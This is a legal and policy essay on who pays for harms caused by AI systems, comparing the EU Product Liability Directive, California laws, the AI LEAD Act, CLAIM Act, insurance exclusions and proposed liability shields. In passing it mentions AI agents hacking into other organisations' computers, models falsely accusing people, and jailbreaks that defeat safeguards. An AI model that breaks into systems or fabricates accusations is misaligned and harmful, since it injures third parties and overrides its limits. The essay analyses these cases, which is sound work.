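Buiten and colleagues divide responsibility according to what each party controls. AI tends to shift control from users to producers, because a person who relies on a system can do less to prevent its mistakes than someone using an ordinary machine. They would therefore shift more liability to the producer, but not all of it, because the deployer still chooses where to use the system and can supervise it there.

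They also reject the idea that every harmful output proves a defect. A medical system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors will still make some, and waiting for a perfect one could lead to more deaths. They would judge a system by the error rate across all copies running the same algorithm, not by a single failure. *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) similarly ties the definition of a defect to how far the producer and the user each control the risk and are aware of it.

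*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws similar factors from the law on component suppliers, including each company's expertise, the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient, whether a supplier should have foreseen the use, and how far it took part in the harmful outcome. Under these factors, as under the component-part rule in *Garcia*, a laboratory would pay more if it had helped design the shop's assistant.

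De Chiara and colleagues show why the right division of the cost might change over time. In their mathematical model, an expert such as a doctor can use an AI system and then spend effort checking its answer. If the expert is liable, she has good reason to check, but the developer has too little reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, the opposite happens. They find that holding the expert liable is better only when it is critical to make her check. Once the technology is accurate enough, it is better to skip the checking and hold the developer liable.

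In the model, better human checking can also lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. These results are theoretical and assume that the expert can usefully check the answer. A doctor often can, but the shop's employees may know nothing about chemistry, and the assistant answers customers before any employee sees the text. Making the shop liable for failing to check would therefore achieve little, although making it liable for offering chemical advice at all could still make sense.

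Dividing the cost according to control is difficult in practice because an injured customer, who has not seen either company's records, would struggle to prove who controlled what. *Acting with AI* (2026) offers a partial solution, arguing that missing records are "not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court could presume fault against a company that should have kept a record and didn't. That would help the customer more than another list of factors, and it would encourage companies to keep the evidence.

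### Users who intend harm

A user who deliberately causes harm is the least-cost avoider, because he can simply stop. Nobody seriously disputes that he should pay first. But he may be unidentified, penniless or dead, and the prospect of damages is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

The dispute is therefore about whether the user's guilt should excuse the companies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a developer that blames a user for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that he had jailbroken the model, and possibly that its own safeguards had been sufficient. The last requirement matters most, as it would for the company behind Grok. If a common jailbreak worked for months after people reported it, the user is still guilty, but the developer could have prevented the harm with little effort.

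An honest user is in a different position. The customer who followed the cleaning advice chose to rely on it, but he had asked the assistant because he didn't know which products were safe to mix.

### Models that anyone can copy

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can't withdraw the copies or see what people do with them, which changes the result of each test.

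A developer that releases a model's weights can take precautions most easily before release, by removing dangerous material from the training data and testing how hard it is to undo the safeguards. After release, the company that runs a copy is usually the least-cost avoider, because only it can watch the outputs or switch the system off. The developer also can no longer control how much the model is used. It may earn nothing from each use, so it can't charge more for risky ones, and neither it nor an insurer knows how many copies exist.

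In the worked example, suppose the developer releases its model openly and some deployers remove its 6-point safeguard. If half remove it, the safeguard prevents an average of 3 points, or $30,000 of expected harm per deployer, which still exceeds its $20,000 cost. If more than two thirds remove it, it costs more than the harm it prevents. For an open model, a safeguard that is difficult to remove could therefore be a better investment than a stronger one that anybody can delete.

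Making developers strictly liable for everything people do with copies of their open models would probably stop many releases. Much of an open model's benefit goes to researchers and small businesses, so the developer can't use it to pay damages. But freeing the developer from all liability would reward it for giving up control. A better rule would hold it liable for carelessness before release, including failing to consider modifications it could easily foresee. A company that removes a safeguard or runs the model as a service should be liable for what it does afterwards.

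This can leave a victim without compensation. If a teenager runs a modified copy at home and injures someone, the teenager can't pay, there is no commercial deployer, and the developer may have been careful. No division of liability would compensate the victim without making a careful developer pay, so uncompensated injuries are a drawback of open release that has to be weighed against its benefits.

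### What the contracts already do

AI companies have used their consumer terms to divide the cost without waiting for courts. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. Two people reviewed each service's terms using a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator resolved their disagreements.

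All six services made the user solely responsible for outputs and liable if a third party complained about them. None accepted liability for outputs or promised they would be accurate. Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable, because a user can't inspect the model or the instructions the company adds to each prompt. If an output breaks the rules, the user can only change the prompt and hope for a better result.

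A study by Edwards and colleagues examined the terms of 13 providers and concluded that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as platforms do under copyright law. Through these contracts, the companies claim a position much like the one Section 230 gives platforms by statute, although their own models generate the text.

Users can fairly be held responsible for repeating an AI-generated accusation, but not for the accusation itself if they asked an innocent question. Pandit and colleagues studied only consumer terms and focused on the European Union, where courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms. EU law's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury.

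Large customers can get better terms. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software generates. They think the promise can both encourage people to use the software and commit Microsoft to avoiding infringement. The company with the most control accepts the risk, as economists would recommend, but it does so for customers with bargaining power rather than the people who most need protection.

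The contractor agreed to none of these contracts, so they don't bind him, and he can sue the laboratory whatever its terms say about users. If he wins, the laboratory might seek reimbursement from a user who accepted its terms, but that is a separate dispute, and the contractor keeps his damages even if the user can't pay. Here even that claim may be unavailable, because the shop's customer never accepted the laboratory's terms. The laboratory would then have to seek reimbursement from the shop under their contract.

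### Are insurers excluding AI?

Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies, and some already do. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude them. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that resulted from any use of AI.

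Smaller businesses are more likely to encounter the standard forms published in July 2025 by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the US market. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Personal and advertising injury normally includes defamation, so a furniture shop with this exclusion would have no cover under its general liability policy for either the false accusation or the fumes. A narrower form removes only personal and advertising injury, so the shop would lose cover for the false accusation but keep it for the fumes. The third applies to a business's products and finished work.

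Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Almost all concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Under the broadest exclusion, a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job.

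These records show what insurers have filed with state regulators, not how many policies they have issued, and Trades Coverage sells insurance. A lawyer quoted by Jergler said insurers were still deciding how to use the exclusions, and that their extent might not become clear until businesses renewed their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI. That omission may help a business in court, but it can also lead to an expensive dispute with its insurer while an injured customer is suing. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have started to state expressly that they cover AI.

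The largest developers may be unable to buy enough insurance. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had also failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Weil's compulsory insurance would therefore need a market that doesn't yet exist for the largest risks.

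For ordinary accidents, AI exclusions in insurance policies weaken any rule that relies on deployers. The deployer in the worked example had $100,000 and no insurance. If it could buy $1 million of cover, its $10,000 precaution would save the insurer $20,000, and the insurer could offer a discount large enough to make the precaution worthwhile. A deployer whose policy excludes AI gets no such discount, and its victims can collect only what it owns. Until such cover is widely available, victims can be fully compensated only if the developer is at least the backup payer.

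In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier companies create a mutual insurer, owned by its members. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. Members would have a financial reason to object to each other's carelessness, and they know more about the technology than an ordinary insurer does. But they might agree on standards that suit them all, and a single disaster could hurt every member's finances just when the insurer needed their money.

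## Which laws and bills assign liability for AI harms, and to whom?

When a business has no insurance for AI accidents, a victim's chances of compensation depend heavily on which other company the law makes liable. Judges have so far decided this mainly under general tort law, but legislators have started to write rules for AI. The European Union has gone furthest, and several American states have enacted narrower statutes. The federal proposals described here had not become law by early December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

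### Software as a product in Europe

European manufacturers have been strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether this covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) resolves this by defining software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treating the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national legislation.

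A chatbot already on the market stays under the old rules until an update or its own continued learning substantially changes it, at which point the law treats it as a new product. A developer that often replaces the model behind its chatbot could therefore come under the new rules within months.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some misuse. The preamble adds that a list of warnings does not make a dangerous product safe, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Both points are unfavourable to chatbot companies, which rely on general warnings and often cannot predict a particular answer.

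The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard without the company's records. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the company doesn't comply, the judge presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as a legal duty to keep logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the judge also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

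Another presumption seems designed for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. According to the preamble, national laws often demand a high degree of probability, so "likely" can be a much easier standard to meet. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

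Its most relevant defence for AI applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. A developer might succeed with it if its model failed in an entirely new way, but not if the model invented facts or recommended a dangerous mixture, because researchers have known about such failures for years. Manufacturers can normally also escape liability by proving that a defect arose after they released the product, but a developer cannot do so if the defect came from software or updates it still controls.

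Several companies may be jointly and severally liable for the same injury, including the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as a model built into an assistant. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's European representative is liable too. An ordinary distributor is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month.

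None of the liable parties can use a contract to limit what they owe the victim. The victim's own fault may reduce the award, but a third party's fault does not. If a user jailbreaks a defective model and injures someone else, the model's developer therefore owes the victim the full amount, even though the user is also to blame.

The EU Directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, though supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A researcher who gives a model away is not liable under the Directive, even if the release was careless, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. The exemption protects hobbyists and universities, but it gives non-commercial developers no reason to make safeguards hard to remove.

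### Harms the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could help people who blame a chatbot for a mental illness. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work, so it offers little to a business that a hacking agent has attacked.

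The list does not include damage to reputation, and financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. Member states may not add to the list, because the Directive forbids them to give more or less protection within its scope. They can still allow compensation for these harms under other laws, such as defamation law.

A less obvious limit is that information is not a product. In the *KRONE* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The American ruling on the mushroom encyclopedia was similar, and both cases look uncomfortably like the assistant's advice about cleaning products.

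The preamble of the new Directive keeps this distinction, with e-books and media files as examples. But it also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's answer exists only because the software runs. Legislators extended product liability to AI systems partly because those systems can behave unexpectedly, so excluding most of what a chatbot does would be strange. The injured customer seems to have the better argument, though the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

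### The directive the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue under national laws that require fault. It could have helped them claim for harms that product liability leaves out, including damage to reputation where national law compensates it. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the judge could have presumed that the breach caused the output. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where proof was excessively difficult.

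The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and formally withdrew it that October. Some governments and industry groups had doubted that Europe needed liability rules beyond the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act, and the Commission was trying to simplify its digital laws. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies and victims would face legal uncertainty.

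The withdrawal left a gap that the proposal would only partly have filled. The contractor would still have had to prove that the laboratory or the shop was careless, which is his main difficulty.

### What American states have enacted

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A business in California therefore could not use the argument that the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

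AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that its model acted alone. It creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. In a negligence case, arguing that no careful developer would have foreseen what the model did was always a stronger defense than arguing that the model acted alone, so AB 316 probably changes few results. Utah adopted a similar rule in 2024 for violations of its consumer-protection laws.

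SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, imposes duties on the operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

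Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family in the position of Megan Garcia, whose son used Character.AI, would not need an expert to establish that a careful company has a suicide protocol, because the statute requires one. The family would still have to connect the missing protocol to the injury. The law does not apply to a bot that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not help either victim of the furniture shop's assistant.

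Some other states leave enforcement to officials. New York requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but only its attorney general can seek penalties. Texas prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. Victims cannot sue under the Texas law, and the attorney general has to prove that intention, which will rarely exist for a general chatbot. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024), by contrast, allows private suits, including against those who supply a tool whose main purpose is to imitate people's voices or likenesses without permission. A general-purpose model is unlikely to meet that description.

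### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. PolicyRisk lists Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, among its later cosponsors. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Durbin leaves the Senate in January 2027, so another senator would have to lead the effort with Hawley after that.

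The bill treats AI systems as products and gives victims four possible claims against a developer:

- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- It distributed the system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people who used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

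Like the *Restatement*, the design claim requires a reasonable alternative design, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". A jury may infer a defect from the circumstances if defects usually cause that kind of accident. If the developer broke an applicable safety law, its system is automatically defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Obeying the law helps the developer but does not guarantee that it wins.

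The fourth claim imposes strict liability, even on a developer that took "all possible care". It does not require an alternative design, and the bill does not otherwise define a defective condition. The wording resembles the older test based on what consumers would expect. A plaintiff who cannot suggest a better design for a language model would naturally choose this claim, which makes the missing definition important.

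A deployer is liable as a developer would be only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A modification is substantial only if it changed the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Using the system as the developer intended is never misuse. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the case against a deployer that neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it.

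However, the deployer is liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A shop that runs a free model from a foreign laboratory could owe everything the laboratory would have owed. This gives businesses a good reason to choose developers that can pay, and the bill helps them do so by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

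The drafting is flawed because "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. This works well for someone who deliberately makes abusive images with Grok, because he would be liable as a developer if that was contrary to Grok's intended use. But if the laboratory went bankrupt, the contractor could apparently also sue the customer who had only asked about shelves, which the senators can hardly have intended.

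The rule on joint fault is confusing too. It makes a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Read literally, that limit defeats the usual purpose of joint and several liability. A developer with 30 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 injury would owe only $30,000, even if the deployer that misused its system was bankrupt.

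Under the bill, harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury and emotional distress, which makes the bill much broader than the European Directive. Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill does not list companies, so Wolf River Electric could not sue Google under it, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. Developers could not use their contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier, and developers would probably challenge that provision in court.

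The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July that also treats the developer as the manufacturer. But under this bill, developers, distributors and deployers can all be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. A frontier developer could not use contracts to pass its liability to other businesses. This is closer to the European approach, and it would keep a careless deployer in the lawsuit even when the developer can pay.

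### Removing Section 230 for AI

The AI LEAD Act does not amend Section 230, so a developer could still try to claim immunity under it. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed removing that immunity in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Their bill would have allowed any civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI, but it kept the protection for removing offensive material in good faith. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

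The bill would not have made anyone liable. It would have had little effect on false accusations that a model composed, because Section 230 very likely doesn't cover them. It would have mattered more for AI summaries and rewritten advertisements, where the law is uncertain, and it could have ended arguments like the one in *Bouck* at the start of a case.

The word "involves" is too broad. A forum that used generative AI to translate a user's defamatory post accurately might lose its protection, even though the translation added nothing unlawful. The material contribution test better separates such cases from those in which the AI contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 goes much further. It would repeal Section 230 entirely two years after becoming law, including for services that have nothing to do with AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's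 *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

### Bills about agents that hack

After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the Trump administration argued that existing liability law was a better response than new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the main federal hacking law requires intent. Gabriel Weil, who supports strict liability for developers, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, without anyone being liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, adds that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or whether the user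 shares responsibility.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft, so it was not yet a formal bill. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, emphasises that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That is a sensible priority because the owner of a hacked computer has usually never dealt with the developer and had no chance to refuse the risk.

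Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, chose a fault-based standard. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as holding AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc instead describes a duty on developers to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence than recklessness.

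The standard of fault could decide a case. A company that Anthropic's models broke into during security tests might well prove that the configuration error behind the incident was careless. To prove recklessness, the company would normally have to show that someone at Anthropic knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Under the strict liability Trahan proposes, it would not have to prove either.

Hawley presented his plan at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes support from senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability over misuse. However, Roll Call reports that most other Republicans on the panel were closer to the president's position and worried about competition with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive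 practices could already be used against AI companies. He also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, partly because laws that require intent were written for people.

### A duty of care for the most advanced models

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text by mid-September.

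Victims can sue to enforce the ordinary duty of care in negligence, but Congress could let only the government enforce the duty in this bill. Even if victims could sue, the bill would probably not help someone injured by a cleaning tip from an AI, because it concerns disasters such as biological or nuclear attacks.

Congress is divided over whether child safety legislation should impose a duty of reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement, while the House passed its KIDS Act without that duty.

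### The measures compared

| Measure | Who is liable | Standard | Defences or limits | Who may sue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including AI developers and component makers; importers and some others | Strict liability for defects | Defect nobody could have discovered; victim's own fault; no claim for reputation | Injured people | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December |
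| EU AI Liability Directive | Whoever is at fault under national law | Fault, with help in proving causation | Company could rebut the presumption | Anyone with a claim under national law | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Adds no new liability | Existing law | Bars the defence that AI acted autonomously; leaves others | Anyone with an existing claim | In force |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Breach of specific duties | Excludes customer-service bots | People injured by a violation | In force |
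| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system, or replace an absent developer | Negligence, broken promise or strict liability | Harm caused solely by a substantial modification, for strict liability | Individuals and attorneys general | Not enacted |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Adds no new liability | Existing law | Removes most Section 230 protection | Anyone with an existing claim | Lapsed in January 2025 |
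| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents | Strict liability | Reasonable care is no defence | People harmed by agents, including third parties | Discussion draft released in October |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and users of agents | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits, depending on the report | Concerns hacking | Victims, with criminal charges also possible | Introduced; not enacted |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Companies could challenge a blocked release | Unsettled in September | Not enacted |

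### The fumes and the false accusation

The customer who breathed the fumes has a good claim in Europe if the court accepts that the assistant's advice is part of a product. She was physically injured, and the public is entitled to expect that a shop's assistant will not recommend a poisonous mixture. If the assistant carries the shop's name, the shop may count as its manufacturer, while the laboratory is the manufacturer of a component. She can then claim full compensation from either, and a warning that answers may contain mistakes would not by itself defeat her claim.

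The laboratory has one defence that the shop lacks. As a component maker, it is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, so it could argue that the shop caused the problem by instructing the assistant always to give a definite answer. If that argument succeeds, the shop has to pay all the compensation.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the same customer would bring her claim against the laboratory. She could propose an alternative design, such as training the model to warn about dangerous mixtures, or rely on strict liability. The shop would be dismissed from the case if it had used the model as intended and the laboratory could pay, even though one sentence in the assistant's instructions might have prevented the accident. The shop would be in a weaker position if it had built the assistant itself, because the bill defines developers to include anyone who designs or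 produces an AI application.

Under the draft CLAIM Act, she would not have to prove carelessness, but the draft concerns harm by agents, and an assistant that only answers questions may not qualify as one. If it had also ordered the two products for her, she could more easily argue that it was acting as an agent. The supplier whose computer a shopping agent broke into has a much more natural claim under the draft. If that supplier is a company, it could not recover under the European Directive.

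The contractor cannot get compensation under the European Directive, because a false accusation of fraud damages only his reputation and income. He would have to use national law. A German court might prohibit the statement, as the Munich court did with Google's, but he would generally need to prove fault to get damages.

The AI LEAD Act expressly covers reputational injury, so as written it would let the contractor hold the laboratory strictly liable for the accusation. The Constitution probably prevents this in many cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, at least when the statement concerns a public matter, and the same free-speech clause binds Congress. In those cases the contractor would have to prove that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care, much as he does now, though he could recover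 his legal fees if he won.

The bill would help him less against the shop. If the shop ignored emailed proof that he had no criminal record and the assistant repeated the accusation, the shop would be the easiest company to blame. But ignoring an email neither modifies nor misuses the model, so a judge would have to dismiss the shop from a claim under the bill if the laboratory could pay. He would need to sue the shop for defamation under state law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict. The CLAIM Act fits him in one respect, because he is a third party who never used the assistant, but he too would first have to show that a system that only talked to a customer was an agent.

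## Should AI developers get a conditional shield of their own?

Some lawmakers want developers to pay for more of the harm their models cause, but others have proposed shielding developers from liability. Most of these shields resemble the copyright safe harbour more than Section 230, because a developer would have to do something in return for protection, such as publishing its model's instructions or passing an audit.

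### What a shield would be for

Supporters of a shield argue first that the law is unsettled. Judges have not decided whether a chatbot's answer is a product, whose state of mind counts in a libel case, or how careful a developer has to be. A large company can pay lawyers until the courts decide, but a start-up facing a $500,000 legal bill may withdraw its product. Developers might also avoid whole subjects. A developer that could be liable for every mistaken answer about medicine might stop its model from discussing medicine, even though most of the answers would have been correct and some of the people asking can't afford a doctor.

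Legal uncertainty is a reason for a clear rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a shield. A statute that made developers strictly liable for physical injuries would settle many of the same questions. The need to encourage investment, one argument for Section 230, is also a weaker reason to shield AI companies, since they have raised enormous sums without a shield.

The main objection to a shield is that developers make the output, so a victim who can't sue the developer may have nobody left to sue. The largest developers can also afford to pay. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), argues that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. An early shield may also be hard to remove. In thirty years, Congress has narrowed Section 230 only for particular harms, partly because so many businesses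 now depend on it.

### Disclosure in return for immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers AI tools that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use when they serve clients. If such a tool makes an error, the developer is immune from civil liability provided that it has published two documents and keeps them up to date:

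- A *model card*, which describes the sources of the training data, the tests, the intended uses and the known limitations.
- A *model specification*, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden system instructions and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training.

The developer must also tell professionals how the tool is known to fail. It may withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. The shield does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Lummis's office (2025) said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

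That is fair, and the disclosures would be useful because a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can look for its mistakes. She is already liable to the patient if she carelessly misses one. But by De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning, the bill makes less sense for a tool so accurate that her checking adds little.

The bill can also leave a patient with no one to sue. Suppose a developer skips an obvious test, and as a result its tool misreads a scan in a way that no competent radiologist would notice. The radiologist was not careless, so she owes nothing. The developer was careless but probably not reckless, so it owes nothing either.

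The rule on updates has a similar weakness, because it gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a serious new failure. If a developer learns on 1 March that its tool overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, and a patient is injured on 20 March, the developer seems to keep its immunity unless a judge finds its silence reckless. If the documents still haven't been updated in April, a patient injured then would have to show that the missing update caused the injury.

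Small companies might find the conditions hard to meet. The bill also treats a firm that sells another company's model under its own name as a developer. That firm can write a model card for its product, but it can't publish the other company's training instructions unless that company discloses them.

AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a science-policy bill tracker, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Even if enacted, the bill would not affect the furniture shop's two victims, because no licensed professional stood between them and the assistant.

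### How California's shield disappeared

SB 813 originally contained a much broader shield, but it became law without one. Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version would have required California's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

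The Judiciary Committee's analysis illustrates the problem with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The analysis adds that such a company would have reason not to look for dangers, because what it learned might help prove intent.

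The committee also expected the certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could adapt safety standards faster than a government agency. Trial lawyers opposed it, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, which complained that the criteria were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies.

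In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*. A judge would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but the victim could have rebutted this with evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption too. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Audits are voluntary, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approved auditors.

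The result is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for. They argued that judges and juries can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A developer can now present a rigorous audit as evidence of care, and the victim can reply that the auditor never tested for the danger that injured her. But an audit won't give a small developer the protection it may need most, which is an early end to a weak case.

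### Less liability for larger disasters

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, an Illinois bill known as SB 3444, would protect only the developers of very large models, meaning those that cost more than $100 million in computing or exceed a threshold of computing power. The shield would cover only "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled that harm, either through somebody making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

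A developer would not be liable for such a disaster unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and publish a summary of its test results. The bill lists the topics a protocol must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

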